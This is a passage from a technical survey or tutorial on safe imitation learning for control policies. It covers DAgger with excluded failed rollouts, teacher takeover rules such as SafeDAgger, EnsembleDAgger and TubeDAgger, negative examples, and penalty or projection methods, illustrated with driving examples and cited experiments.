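    for each rollout:
        if it contains a violation: skip it        # drop the rollout
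        for each state s in it:
            if s comes after a violation: skip s   # drop samples
            add (s, teacher's action in s) to D
    student = tree fitted to D
    f = student's failure rate in test rollouts
    if f <= f_collect: driver = student
    else: driver = teacher                         # bar from collection
    if f <= f_final: add student to candidates     # else bar from selection

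if candidates is empty: return fallback
else: return the candidate with the highest return
```

An engineer would use only one of the two "skip" lines, because a dropped rollout has no samples left to drop.

The fallback is used when every student fails. It could be the teacher, if the teacher is fast enough to deploy, or a cautious hand-written controller. Returning the least bad student instead would make `f_final` pointless.

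The limit for collection should usually be looser than the limit for selection. The first students are often poor, so a strict `f_collect` would put the teacher in control round after round. DAgger would then become behaviour cloning with more data. The training data would never include the situations that the students' own mistakes lead to, so the students might keep failing the test. An engineer can avoid this by starting with a loose limit and tightening it, or by letting failing students drive only in a simulator.

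### Useless states and real crashes

Excluding failed students and rollouts keeps useless states out of the training data. Suppose a simulation keeps running after a crash, and a car that leaves the road at step 50 of 200 sits in a ditch for the other 150 steps. If an early student does this in 60 of 100 rollouts, 9,000 of its 20,000 recorded states show a car in a ditch. The teacher has never visited these states, so its labels for them may be meaningless, but a small tree can still use several splits to reproduce them.

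VIPER's weights should nearly remove these states, since no action makes much difference in a ditch. However, the teacher's Q-function wasn't trained on ditches either, so the weights may be wrong. The problem doesn't arise in the overtaking task, where a collision ends the episode.

Barring a student from collection also prevents real damage. If a student crashes in 30 per cent of simulated drives, it would probably crash about 30 times in 100 drives on a test track. Dropping the failed rollouts afterwards would not prevent those crashes. The student has to be tested in a simulator for this benefit to hold, because testing it on the track would cause the same crashes.

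Excluding unsafe students from selection corrects a weakness of VIPER, which in the earlier example preferred a tree that crashed in one drive out of 100 because it had a higher average reward. A limit of zero crashes would rule out that tree if it crashed during testing. Such a rule may be why the tree in the 2021 driving study was safer than its teacher. The chosen student's test score will slightly overstate its performance, since luck affects which student scores best, but the rule removes no training data.

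### The icy bend

Excluding failed rollouts disproportionately removes data on the situations where the student fails most often. Suppose a student completes 100 rollouts, 8 of which pass through an icy bend. Six of those 8 end in a crash, and all the other rollouts succeed. Excluding the failures leaves 94 rollouts, 2 of which pass through the bend, so the share of rollouts that include the bend falls from 8 to 2.1 per cent.

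Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let $p(s)$ be the probability that a rollout passes through state $s$. Among the rollouts that succeed, this probability is

$$p(s \mid \text{success}) = p(s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s)}{P(\text{success})} .$$

For the bend, this is $0.08 \times 0.25 / 0.94$, or 0.021. The fraction is smallest for the states where the student is most likely to fail, so exclusion has the opposite effect to a near-miss weight. An engineer could restore the bend's share by giving the two surviving rollouts four times the weight of the others. But if the student crashes every time it enters the bend above a certain speed, those states disappear from the data and reweighting cannot restore them.

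DAgger's guarantee doesn't survive this change. Its bound depends on $\epsilon$, the student's error rate in all the states it visits. Let $\epsilon_S$ be its error rate in successful rollouts, $\epsilon_F$ its error rate in failed ones and $P_F$ its failure rate. If all rollouts have the same length,

$$\epsilon = (1-P_F)\,\epsilon_S + P_F\,\epsilon_F \;\le\; \epsilon_S + P_F .$$

Training on successful rollouts reduces only $\epsilon_S$. In the example, $P_F$ is 0.06, so a student that perfectly matches the teacher in the remaining data could still err in 6 per cent of the states it visits. Over the earlier 200 steps, with a cost of at most 5 per mistake, the bound on the extra cost is therefore 60 rather than zero. Collecting more rollouts and filtering them the same way doesn't lower this bound. It reaches zero only if the student stops failing, but the filter removes the examples that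 would teach the student to avoid failure.

The teacher's labels in the remaining bend states are still correct, so a large network might learn the right response from two rollouts, but a small tree has more trouble. Suppose one leaf covers both the bend and 30 states from ordinary roads where the teacher keeps its speed, and each pass through the bend adds 5 states where the teacher brakes. With all 8 passes, the leaf has 40 "brake" labels and 30 "keep speed" labels, so it outputs "brake". With only 2 passes, it has 10 "brake" labels and 30 "keep speed" labels, so it outputs "keep speed". The next student then enters the bend too fast and crashes, and the filter again deletes the bend states from the failed rollout.

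*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an extreme example of an unsafe policy learned from only safe demonstrations. An expert crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, and each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The expert enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6 per cent. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations that never entered an unsafe cell, as if the unsafe ones had been filtered out. It used apprenticeship learning, which infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The inferred reward was high at the goal but did not distinguish unsafe cells from ordinary ones nearby, and the resulting policy entered an unsafe cell with probability 82.6 per cent.

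A DAgger student should be less badly affected because, unlike that learner, it can ask a teacher for labels. But the same bias can mislead an engineer who evaluates the student on filtered rollouts, because the failures are missing from the validation data too.

### Keeping the states before the crash

A simple fix is to keep the teacher-labelled states up to the crash and drop only those after it. The table compares the rules for the same student. The row for collection covers the case where the student failed its test before driving any of the 100 rollouts.

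| Rule | Student's rollouts in the data | Passes through the icy bend |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 100 | 8 |
| Bar the student from collection | 0 | 0 |
| Drop failed rollouts | 94 | 2 |
| Drop states after the crash | 100, of which 6 end early | 8 |
| Bar the student from selection | 100 | 8 |

If the engineer excludes the student from data collection, the teacher drives through the bend instead, probably slowly, so the data contain no examples of entering too fast.

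Cutting each rollout at the crash makes DAgger's theory apply again. The remaining states are exactly those the student would visit in a task where the first crash ends the episode, and the bookkeeping equation holds for that task. If the only penalty is 1 for a crash, the expected total penalty is the probability of crashing, so the analysis covers the failure rate but not damage after the first impact.

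Cutting a rollout at the first violation suits crashes better than milder violations. If a violation means coming within 20 metres of another car, the most useful states may be those just after it, where the teacher shows how to restore the gap. Cutting at the violation would delete every such recovery, so the engineer should cut only where the car can no longer continue.

Some of the last states before a crash are also unrecoverable, but they are few compared with the ditch states, and the engineer can identify them with the same reachability check used for artificial near misses.

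Like DAgger, the repair needs a teacher that gives good labels in states the teacher would never have reached on its own. The scripted teacher in the car-racing simulator did not label such states well.

### When the driver's own actions are the labels

In behaviour cloning, the label is whatever the driver did, so the last steps before a crash record the mistake. An engineer should drop these steps, but keep them when using DAgger.

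Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, tested this kind of exclusion on simulated household robots. Their software gives every object a health score that starts at 100 and falls when the robot hits, squeezes, overheats or wets it. Human operators demonstrated five tasks: shelving a cereal box among bottles, lifting an egg, adding wood to a fire, pouring water near a laptop and wiping a countertop. There were 60 or 90 demonstrations per task, and in half of them the operator could see the health scores. The researchers then cloned policies from five versions of the data:

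- all demonstrations;
- only those recorded with visible health scores;
- only those recorded without them;
- only demonstrations in which no object's health ever fell below 95;
- all demonstrations, minus every time step whose next eight steps caused more than a set amount of damage.

Each policy ran 30 times per task, and a run counted as safe if the robot finished the task with every health score above 95. The policy trained on all the data finished wiping the countertop in every run, but safely in only 35 per cent. The policies cloned from demonstrations recorded without visible scores also finished many tasks unsafely. Across the five tasks, dropping whole demonstrations, dropping single time steps or keeping only the demonstrations recorded with visible scores raised safe completion substantially and lowered task completion only slightly.

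Removing time steps preserves more data, but Balaji and colleagues note that it is short-sighted when the window is small. If the robot grips an egg badly and drops it twenty steps later, an eight-step window removes the drop but keeps the bad grip.

The researchers also tested two of the tasks on a real robot arm, with ten trials per task. A policy cloned from demonstrations without damage completed 75 per cent of trials and completed 65 per cent safely. A policy cloned only from demonstrations by operators who could not see health scores completed 70 per cent, but just 5 per cent safely. This comparison overstates the effect of the filter, because the filtered data also included demonstrations by operators who could see the damage as it happened.

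These results are consistent with the icy-bend calculation, because the driver there can't avoid the bend, while most of these tasks offer a gentler method as well as a tempting shortcut that risks damage. Dropping damaging demonstrations removes examples of the shortcut, and the student can finish the task without needing to recover from it. In the cereal-box task, the policy trained on demonstrations without damage moved more often towards the side of the shelf without fragile objects.

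An older experiment also supports dropping unsafe samples from cloned data. In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) simulated a robot arm that had to lift objects out of containers without touching the sides. They used PARROT, an earlier method that learns from recorded tasks which actions are useful, then uses this to speed up reinforcement learning on new tasks. When they added unsafe steps from successful runs to PARROT's training data, its success rate fell and its violations rose.

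Yet removing those steps did not make PARROT safe either. After training only on safe steps from successful runs, it still assigned high probabilities to many unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of such generative models, which can assign high probabilities to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

### Failures as negative examples

An engineer can instead keep the failures and train the student to avoid them. SAFER does this by raising the probability of safe actions and lowering that of unsafe ones:

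$$\log p(a_{\text{safe}} \mid s, z) \;-\; \kappa \log p(a_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s, z) ,$$

where $z$ summarises the recent camera images and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the second term. The second term has no limit, since the logarithm falls forever as the probability approaches zero, so the researchers stop updating it if training starts to diverge.

The next table averages their results over six new tasks, with 50,000 steps of reinforcement learning on each.

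| Method | Success rate | Violations during training |
|---|---|---|
| PARROT, safe data only | 15.8% | 1,757 |
| PARROT with the summary $z$, safe data only | 12.7% | 3,080 |
| SAFER, with unsafe actions as negative examples | 60.6% | 473 |

Negative examples probably account for much of the difference between the last two rows, but SAFER also restricted the robot to a central range of actions, chosen so that at most 15 per cent of them were unsafe in the recorded data.

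This method needs a safety label for every step. Often the engineer knows only which rollouts failed. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, call a rollout good if its return is high enough and its cost is within the limit, and bad if its return is too low or its cost exceeds the limit. Starting from rollouts of an existing policy, the simplest version of their method maximises

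$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\Big[\sum_t \ln \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] - (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[\sum_t \phi\big(\ln \hat\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\Big] ,$$

where $\phi$ is an increasing function with a finite range, which keeps the second term from growing without limit.

Hoang and colleagues prove that the ideal solution gives every bad rollout a probability of zero and keeps the good ones in their original proportions. This is the starting policy's distribution conditional on success, which is also what dropping failed rollouts produces. In the icy bend example, the ideal student would pass through the bend in 2.1 per cent of drives and never slide. No driver can achieve this if the road determines how often the bend appears and sliding depends partly on the ice. They acknowledge that the environment may make the ideal solution impossible.

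In their experiments on two simulated navigation tasks, cloning only good data gave high returns but exceeded the cost limit. Adding the negative term to plain cloning produced policies that were either unsafe or earned little. A more elaborate version trains a classifier to distinguish the states and actions of bad rollouts from those of good rollouts and the current policy, then uses reinforcement learning to move the policy away from the bad ones. Across six tasks, it earned the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. It did worse with only good or only bad rollouts than with both on the two tasks where the researchers tested this. This version keeps collecting new rollouts, so an engineer with a fixed data set cannot expect the same results.

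Labeling whole rollouts as good or bad can also penalize the wrong action. Suppose all 8 drivers in the icy bend brake, but 6 brake too late. Braking then appears in 6 bad rollouts and only 2 good ones, so a student may learn to avoid it. With a teacher, the engineer can treat the student's action as a negative example only where the teacher would have acted differently. These negative examples should add little for a network that can match the teacher, since raising the probability of the right action already lowers the others. They could help a small tree, where the engineer can add them as an extra cost in the cost-sensitive leaf rule.

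Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, avoid blaming every action in a failed rollout. As in SafeMIL, they learn a cost estimate from a small set of unsafe rollouts and a large mixed set, here both with high returns. From this they train a cost critic $Q_{\hat c}$, and the student minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\log \hat\pi(a \mid s)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}\big[Q_{\hat c}(s_0, \hat\pi(s_0))\big] .$$

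The first term clones the entire mixed set, including its risky rollouts. The second term penalises the future cost that the critic predicts from the starting states $s_0$. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the student's actions look more costly than those in the data and falls when they look safer.

On three speed-limit tasks and three navigation tasks, this method kept costs close to those of a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. It was also safer overall than four other methods that learned from the same unlabelled rollouts. On the one task where the researchers varied the number of unsafe rollouts, safety gradually worsened as that number fell from 50 to 5. Engineers who routinely delete failed rollouts may therefore be discarding the scarcest part of their data.

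Zhou and Li go further and compute the failures from a model. Their method combines negative examples with a bar on final selection:

1. Start with a policy known to be safe and place it in a set of candidates.
2. Learn a new policy from the expert's demonstrations.
3. Use a probabilistic model checker, a program that calculates the chance of a violation in a finite model, to test whether the policy stays below a limit $p^*$.
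4. If it passes, add it to the candidates. If it fails, compute a *counterexample*, a set of failing rollouts whose total probability exceeds $p^*$, and add that to a separate set.
5. Infer a new reward function that favours the expert's behaviour and separates the candidates from the counterexamples. Train the next policy on it and return to step 3.

After a failure, the method gives the counterexamples more weight relative to the expert. If this produces no further safe policy, the method returns the candidate closest to the expert. Unsafe policies never become candidates, so the returned policy always satisfies the limit in the model. In the worst case, it is the policy from step 1.

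Cart-pole shows that such a fallback may be of little use. The researchers defined a violation as the pole leaning more than 20 degrees while the cart is more than 0.3 units from the centre on the same side.

| Policy | Probability of a violation | Mean steps with the pole up (maximum 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Apprenticeship learning alone | 49.1% | 165 |
| Limit $p^*$ of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit $p^*$ of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
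| Limit $p^*$ of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Starting policy | 0% | 8 |

The starting policy avoids violations by letting the pole fall before the cart has moved far. In a second task, where a car must climb out of a valley without speeding near the edges, a limit of 20 per cent produced a policy that never reached the top in time. For both tasks, the researchers ran the model checker on a model they had built from sampled data, so the guarantee does not cover errors in that model.

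## Letting the teacher take over before the student fails

Exclusion deals with a failed rollout after the crash. In a *takeover*, the teacher replaces the student's action during data collection when the state or the action looks unsafe, to prevent a crash. On the icy bend, a teacher that stepped in early enough would prevent the six crashes. All eight passes through the bend would stay in the data, and each takeover would show the student how to brake there. It is hard to know when the teacher should step in.

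### SafeDAgger: predicting disagreement

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed a version of DAgger called SafeDAgger. It adds a classifier that predicts, without asking the teacher, whether the student's action is close to the teacher's. The correct output in state $s$ is

$$c^*(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \|\hat\pi(s) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 > \tau, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

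where $\tau$ is a fixed threshold. The method works as follows.

1. Record the teacher's driving, and train a first student and a first classifier on it.
2. Let the student drive while the classifier outputs 1, and the teacher whenever it outputs 0.
3. Keep only the states where the output was 0, with the teacher's actions as labels.
4. Add them to the earlier data, retrain the student, retrain the classifier for the new student, and return to step 2.

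Zhang and Cho tested this in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The student steered and braked using images from a front camera. Its teacher was a hand-written controller with access to exact positions and speeds. The classifier received the output of the student's last image-processing layer. Steering ranged from −1 to 1 and $\tau$ was 0.0025, so a steering difference of more than 0.05 counted as unsafe. About 22 per cent of the first training examples exceeded this threshold.

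The researchers then ran the students for up to three laps on each of three new tracks, with and without traffic. A student trained only by behaviour cloning drove perfectly as long as the teacher could take over. The teacher drove 7.1 per cent of the time without traffic and 10.8 per cent with it. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the student drove perfectly without the teacher, and it had improved much faster than DAgger's student. However, at most nine laps per condition is a small test, because a student that failed on one lap in ten would still complete nine in a row 39 per cent of the time.

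SafeDAgger also needs fewer labels. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2017), DAgger needed up to 39 times as many teacher labels as SafeDAgger to produce a training set of the same size.

The drawback of this saving is that step 3 discards any dangerous state for which the classifier wrongly outputs 1. Neither the student nor the classifier then trains on that state, so the classifier may keep making the same mistake. An engineer can reduce this risk by asking the teacher to label a random sample of the states that the classifier passed.

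### Measuring the student's doubt

The next two methods also measure how uncertain the student is. DropoutDAgger uses *dropout*, which switches off a random selection of a network's units, so that the same state produces a slightly different action each time. The actions should cluster together in states that resemble the training data and scatter in unfamiliar ones. The method draws $N$ such actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and computes the share that lie close to the teacher's action:

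$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\|a_j - \pi^*(s)\| \le \tau\big].$$

If $\hat p$ reaches a chosen minimum, the student acts, using the average of its $N$ actions. Otherwise the teacher acts. Suppose the student's ten steering actions average exactly the teacher's value, but only four lie within $\tau$ of it, so $\hat p = 0.4$. A rule that compares only the average with the teacher's action lets the student drive, while DropoutDAgger with a minimum of 0.6 gives control to the teacher.

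Menda and colleagues tested DropoutDAgger on the simulated half-cheetah and on a car that had to leave a square room through a gap in the wall. The car's teacher had its exact position, but the student had only 100 noisy distance readings. They judged safety by the reward that teacher and student earned together, not by counting failures or takeovers. With DropoutDAgger, the pair did about as well as the teacher alone on both tasks. With a plain disagreement threshold, the pair did worse on the half-cheetah but not on the car task.

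Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, replaced dropout with several networks trained on the same data. The student acts only if it meets two conditions:

$$\|\bar a(s) - \pi^*(s)\|^2 \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma^2(s) \le \chi,$$

where $\bar a$ is the average of the networks' actions, $\sigma^2$ is their variance and $\chi$ is the largest variance allowed. Like DropoutDAgger, this rule needs the teacher's action at every step, so it doesn't save labels as SafeDAgger does.

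The researchers tested each condition separately on a task where the student had to stabilise a pendulum. A failure meant reaching a state from which even the teacher could not recover. Over 30 repetitions of six training rounds, the doubt condition led to no failures. The disagreement condition led to failures at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold led to fewer but produced a worse student.

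Under the doubt condition, the student could act in a much smaller part of the state space, yet it learned to stabilise the pendulum from more starting points. The disagreement condition often let the student act in unfamiliar states where its action matched the teacher's only by chance. It was also sometimes needlessly strict in familiar states, which kept the student from exploring nearby.

On the half-cheetah, the pair always scored higher with both conditions combined than with either alone. This experiment again measured scores, not failures or takeovers.

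The student's doubt indicates danger only if the teacher normally keeps well away from hazards, so that unfamiliar states are the risky ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that this fails where the teacher often has to pass close to a hazard. Overtaking, for example, always brings the car alongside another. A student can therefore be confident and wrong in states close to a hazard.

A single decision tree gives no variance estimate, but an engineer can fit ten trees to different resamples of the data. The teacher could then take over whenever fewer than eight of them choose the same action.

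### TubeDAgger: staying near the teacher's usual path

Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, base the takeover on where the system is and ignore what the student proposes. Before training, they compute a *reach tube* from the teacher's rollouts. For each time step $t$, the tube gives a region that should contain the states the teacher can reach, with a chosen probability (0.8 in their experiments). The distance of the current state from the centre $c_t$ of that region, as a share of its radius $r_t$, is

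$$\rho_t = \frac{\|A_t(s_t - c_t)\|}{r_t},$$

where the matrix $A_t$ rescales the state so that the region becomes a ball. The teacher takes over when $\rho_t$ exceeds an upper threshold and returns control when it falls below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds, which comes from an earlier method called LazyDAgger, prevents rapid switching.

Suppose the teacher is usually 30 to 50 metres behind a lorry ten seconds into a drive, so the centre is 40 metres and the radius is 10. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, the teacher takes over if the gap is below 32 or above 48 metres, and returns control once it is between 35 and 45 metres. While the student is driving, it can act differently from the teacher without triggering a takeover as long as the gap stays between 32 and 48 metres.

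Lemmel and colleagues counted how often control switched between student and teacher before the student solved each of four simulated tasks. TubeDAgger had fewer switches than LazyDAgger and never more than EnsembleDAgger. The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper gives two sets of figures. For a four-legged robot called the ant, TubeDAgger's count is 186.5 in one set and 10 in the other, compared with 242 and 171.5 for LazyDAgger.

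The paper also lists the number of teacher actions, but these figures can't be literal counts, because it lists one teacher action and 235 switches for EnsembleDAgger on the ant, and each takeover requires at least one teacher action. The researchers measured reward and did not report failures on these tasks.

Lemmel and colleagues' claim that the method needs no tuning for each task holds only within limits. On the half-cheetah, the student earned a reward of 7,338 with thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, but −340 with thresholds of 1 and 0.9. The method also requires knowing which part of the tube matches the current moment. That works for a robot that repeats the same movement, but traffic differs from one drive to the next. A tube wide enough to cover all of the teacher's positions after ten seconds could include many that are dangerous in the current traffic.

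### Disagreement with the teacher is not danger

A disagreement threshold can trigger unnecessary takeovers and miss necessary ones. Suppose the overtaking car can steer by any amount. On an empty road, the teacher steers straight ahead and the student steers at 0.1. The difference is harmless, but it exceeds SafeDAgger's limit of 0.05 and triggers a takeover. Later, a lorry is 40 centimetres to the right and the student steers towards it at 0.04. If this moves the car half a metre in two seconds, the student hits the lorry without exceeding the limit.

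Zhang and Cho's experiment measured disagreement only in steering. If the teacher brakes behind a stationary car and the student doesn't, but both steer straight ahead, the measured difference is zero. The classifier may still have caught some of these cases, because the first version seemed to flag images that showed other cars or the start of a sharp bend.

Disagreement is an even poorer guide when the teacher is fallible. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, describe a cautious teacher that stays behind a slow car and a student that wants to overtake. Overtaking may be safe, but a disagreement rule returns control to the teacher every time, so the car never gets past. In their method, TS2C, the teacher takes over only if the student's action would lose too much return:

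$$V^{\pi^*}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \hat\pi}\big[Q^{\pi^*}(s,a)\big] > \varepsilon .$$

The left side is the Q-DAgger loss from which VIPER's weights derive, averaged over the student's possible actions. The teacher also takes over if several learned estimates of the Q-values differ too much. The student learns by reinforcement learning from its own actions and the teacher's, rather than purely by imitation, and receives a penalty just before each takeover.

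Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the driving simulator MetaDrive, with 100 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. They used a good, a mediocre and a poor teacher, saved from three stages of training. TS2C's students reached a similar reward with all three. An older method, in which the teacher takes over when it would be unlikely to choose the student's action, produced much worse students with the mediocre and poor teachers. It also led to more crashes and lane departures during training. The researchers set TS2C's thresholds so that the teacher controlled less than 5 per cent of steps on average.

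For safety, an engineer can apply the same idea to violations. The teacher then takes over when

$$Q_c(s,\hat\pi(s)) - Q_c(s,\pi^*(s)) > \varepsilon ,$$

which means that the student's action adds too much risk. The table shows how three rules would respond in four situations, if the cost critic is accurate and the student is confident in familiar states.

| Situation | Disagreement rule | Doubt rule | Added-risk rule |
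|---|---|---|---|
| The student starts a safe overtake; the teacher would stay behind | Takeover | No takeover | No takeover |
| The student edges towards a lorry in a familiar state | No takeover | No takeover | Takeover |
| Both would hold their speed on an empty, unfamiliar road | No takeover | Takeover | No takeover |
| Both would speed up on familiar-looking ice | No takeover | No takeover | No takeover |

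None of the rules detects the danger on the ice, and a takeover wouldn't help because the teacher would make the same mistake.

The added-risk rule needs a low threshold because tolerated risks add up. If the student may add 0.5 percentage points of risk at every step, then by the bookkeeping equation the added risk can add up to 100 percentage points over a 200-step drive. The return version has the same weakness. Xue and colleagues prove that the pair's expected return is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the teacher's. With their settings, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 120 points, six times the reward for reaching the destination.

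### The states that a takeover cuts off

DAgger works because the student trains on the consequences of its own mistakes. A takeover cuts those consequences short. If the teacher always corrects a drift towards the lorry after half a second, the data contain no drifts that last two seconds. After deployment, nobody corrects the drift, so the student reaches states it has never trained on.

Xue and colleagues give a bound on this difference. Let $d_b$ be the distribution of states when the teacher can take over, $d_{\hat\pi}$ the distribution when the student drives alone, and $T(s)$ equal to 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Their result is equivalent to

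$$\|d_b - d_{\hat\pi}\|_1 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_b}\Big[T(s)\,\big\|\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) - \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big\|_1\Big].$$

Both distances range from 0, for identical distributions, to 2, for distributions with no overlap. Suppose both policies are deterministic and choose different actions at every step of a takeover. If the teacher drives 5 per cent of the time and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the bound is $99 \times 0.05 \times 2 = 9.9$, which gives no information because the distance can't exceed 2. The bound becomes useful only when takeovers fill less than about 1 per cent of steps, so infrequent takeovers don't prove that the student can manage alone.

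In *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC*, Pua and Khadiv (2024) trained a student network to control a simulated four-legged walking robot. The teacher used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans the next movements from a model of the robot. This planning takes too much computation for the teacher to label every state.

The teacher took over for at least two seconds whenever the robot's height, tilt or joint angles left a fixed range, such as when it tilted more than 25 degrees. The researchers recorded only the periods when the teacher was in control. They also gave the teacher control for one second at the end of each run, because a robot that stands still would otherwise never trigger a takeover.

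The failure rate exceeded 5 per cent only in the first of ten training rounds, and the teacher controlled the robot about 10 per cent of the time. In tests without the teacher, slightly more than 10 per cent of the students' runs failed. Part of this difference comes from how failure was defined. With the teacher available, a run failed only if the teacher's planning broke down, whereas without the teacher, a run failed if the robot fell or did not keep stepping for at least two thirds of the time.

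Students trained by behaviour cloning did about equally well in the same test, but those trained on the takeover data withstood harder pushes.

An engineer can restore the missing states by making takeovers rarer as training proceeds. Zhang and Cho point out that SafeDAgger becomes ordinary DAgger once $\tau$ is so high that the teacher never steps in. Pua and Khadiv also suggest relaxing their limits gradually. The later rounds should then run in a simulator, since the student will crash more often.

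### Recording a takeover as a near miss

A takeover is a near miss only if the student would probably have caused a violation. The log should therefore contain the state, the teacher's action and the action the student proposed. In a simulator, the engineer can then return to that state and find out what would have happened without help:

```
for each takeover, starting in state s:
    p_student = crash rate in 50 runs from s, student driving
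    p_teacher = crash rate in 50 runs from s, teacher driving
    gap = p_student - p_teacher
    if gap is clearly negative:
        set the example aside for review
    else:
        add (s, teacher's action) to D
        with weight 1 + 30 * max(gap, 0)
```

If the student crashes in 20 of the 50 runs from the state beside the lorry and the teacher crashes in none, the gap is 0.4 and the example gets a weight of 13. If neither crashes after the safe overtake, the example keeps a weight of 1. A clearly negative gap means the teacher drove more dangerously than the student, so its action is a poor label.

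Without a simulator, the engineer can estimate the gap with a cost critic, as in the added-risk rule. But a critic that estimates the teacher's future costs may understate the danger of leaving the student in control.

The later steps of a takeover also belong in the data because they show the recovery, but each takeover counts as one incident. The log also has a selection bias because it contains only the dangers that triggered the rule. Running the same check on a random sample of other states can reveal dangers the rule missed.

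### Testing without help

Suppose the teacher takes over in 30 of 100 drives and prevents every crash, so the measured failure rate is zero. If the student could have recovered on its own in only 20 of those 30 drives, it would crash in the other 10 when driving alone. A test with takeovers cannot distinguish this student from one that would have recovered every time.

If the engineer measures the student's failure rate `f` while the teacher can take over, almost every student will pass, and the exclusion loop will exclude few unsafe ones. The engineer therefore has to run the final test with the teacher switched off, in a simulator or another place where a crash does no harm.

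The exception is a student that will keep its supervisor after deployment. SafeDAgger returns the classifier together with the student, so the classifier could hand control to a human driver on the road. The engineer should then test the whole system, including the time a person needs to take the wheel. In one experiment, Zhang and Cho had the classifier predict disagreement a second ahead and observed a similar trend.

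## Putting the safety constraint into the imitation update

Weights, exclusions and takeovers change the training data, but the student still trains only to match the teacher's actions. If an engineer can write down a limit on actions, they can also add it to the training objective or build it into the student.

A limit of this kind matters most when the student is too simple to match its teacher. *SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) compares two ways of finding controllers that are short formulas. A formula fitted to a neural network's actions violated an obstacle constraint, while one trained directly on the constrained task satisfied the constraints in almost all test scenarios and had up to ten times smaller tracking error. Direct training drops imitation altogether, but it's also possible to keep imitation and add the constraint.

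### A penalty for unsafe actions

Let $C(s)$ be the set of safe actions in state $s$. The simplest method adds a multiple of the constraint violation to the imitation loss:

$$\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\hat\pi(s_i)-\pi^*(s_i)\big\|^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{dist}\big(\hat\pi(s_i),\,C(s_i)\big)^2 .$$

The second term is zero when every action is safe. Unlike a crash penalty in the reward, this $\lambda$ doesn't affect the teacher.

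Suppose the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared or more to avoid a lorry, but the teacher brakes at only 1. The student's braking $b$ minimises $(b-1)^2+\lambda(3-b)^2$, so it falls short of the safe value by $2/(1+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=1$ the student brakes at 2, and with $\lambda=9$ at 2.8. It never reaches 3, because the penalty flattens near the edge of the safe set while the imitation term still decreases towards 1. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (Cao and Borrelli, 2026) proves that every finite $\lambda$ leaves such a bias if, at the best safe solution, the imitation loss still decreases in a direction that leaves the safe set.

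A very large $\lambda$ slows imitation because it requires small training steps. In this example, a step of size $\eta$ is certain to be stable only if $\eta<2/(1+\lambda)$, so with $\lambda=99$, $\eta$ must be below 0.02. On an empty road, where only the imitation term applies, each step would close less than 2 per cent of the gap to the teacher's action. A large $\lambda$ can also make a simple student brake needlessly in other states, as heavy near-miss weights did in the decision-tree leaf.

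Cao and Borrelli measured this trade-off in a simulation where a network pushes an object along a line towards a target near a boundary. The object left its permitted range in 49 per cent of episodes with $\lambda=10$, 10 per cent with $\lambda=100$ and 1 per cent with $\lambda=1{,}000$. But the plans at 1,000 were further from the best safe plans than those at 100.

### One imitation step, then several safety steps

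Cao and Borrelli's own method separates the two aims. It needs a safety filter that can find the safe action nearest to any proposed one, called its *projection* onto the safe set. Training repeats the following steps.

1. Take one gradient step towards the teacher's actions.
2. Compute the student's new action in each training state and project it onto the safe set.
3. Take $k$ gradient steps that move the student's actions towards the projected ones.
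4. Return to step 1, and let $k$ grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Suppose the student brakes at 3 behind the lorry, and the imitation step weakens this to 2.8. If each safety step halves the shortfall, three steps bring the braking back to 2.975. More safety steps shrink the remaining shortfall towards zero, without requiring a smaller imitation step.

The engineer can keep the projected actions fixed throughout step 3 or recompute them before every safety step. With fixed targets, the theoretical guarantee that violations disappear holds only if the network can represent all the projected actions exactly. A network that has to fit many states can rarely do this, so training may stall with some actions still unsafe.

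Recomputed targets need a weaker condition. Changing the network's parameters to correct one state also changes its actions elsewhere, so the actual change differs from the intended one. Let $\kappa_S$ be the size of this error relative to the intended correction. If $\kappa_S$ stays below 1 and $k$ keeps growing, violations in the training states shrink to zero. The imitation steps have a similar relative error $\kappa$. If $\kappa+\kappa_S<1$, the student's eventual distance from the best safe actions is at most

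$$\frac{\kappa+\kappa_S}{1-\kappa-\kappa_S}\,d_* ,$$

where $d_*$ is the distance between the teacher's actions and the safe set. With $\kappa=0.1$ and $\kappa_S=0.3$, the bound is two thirds of $d_*$. It is zero if the teacher is already safe.

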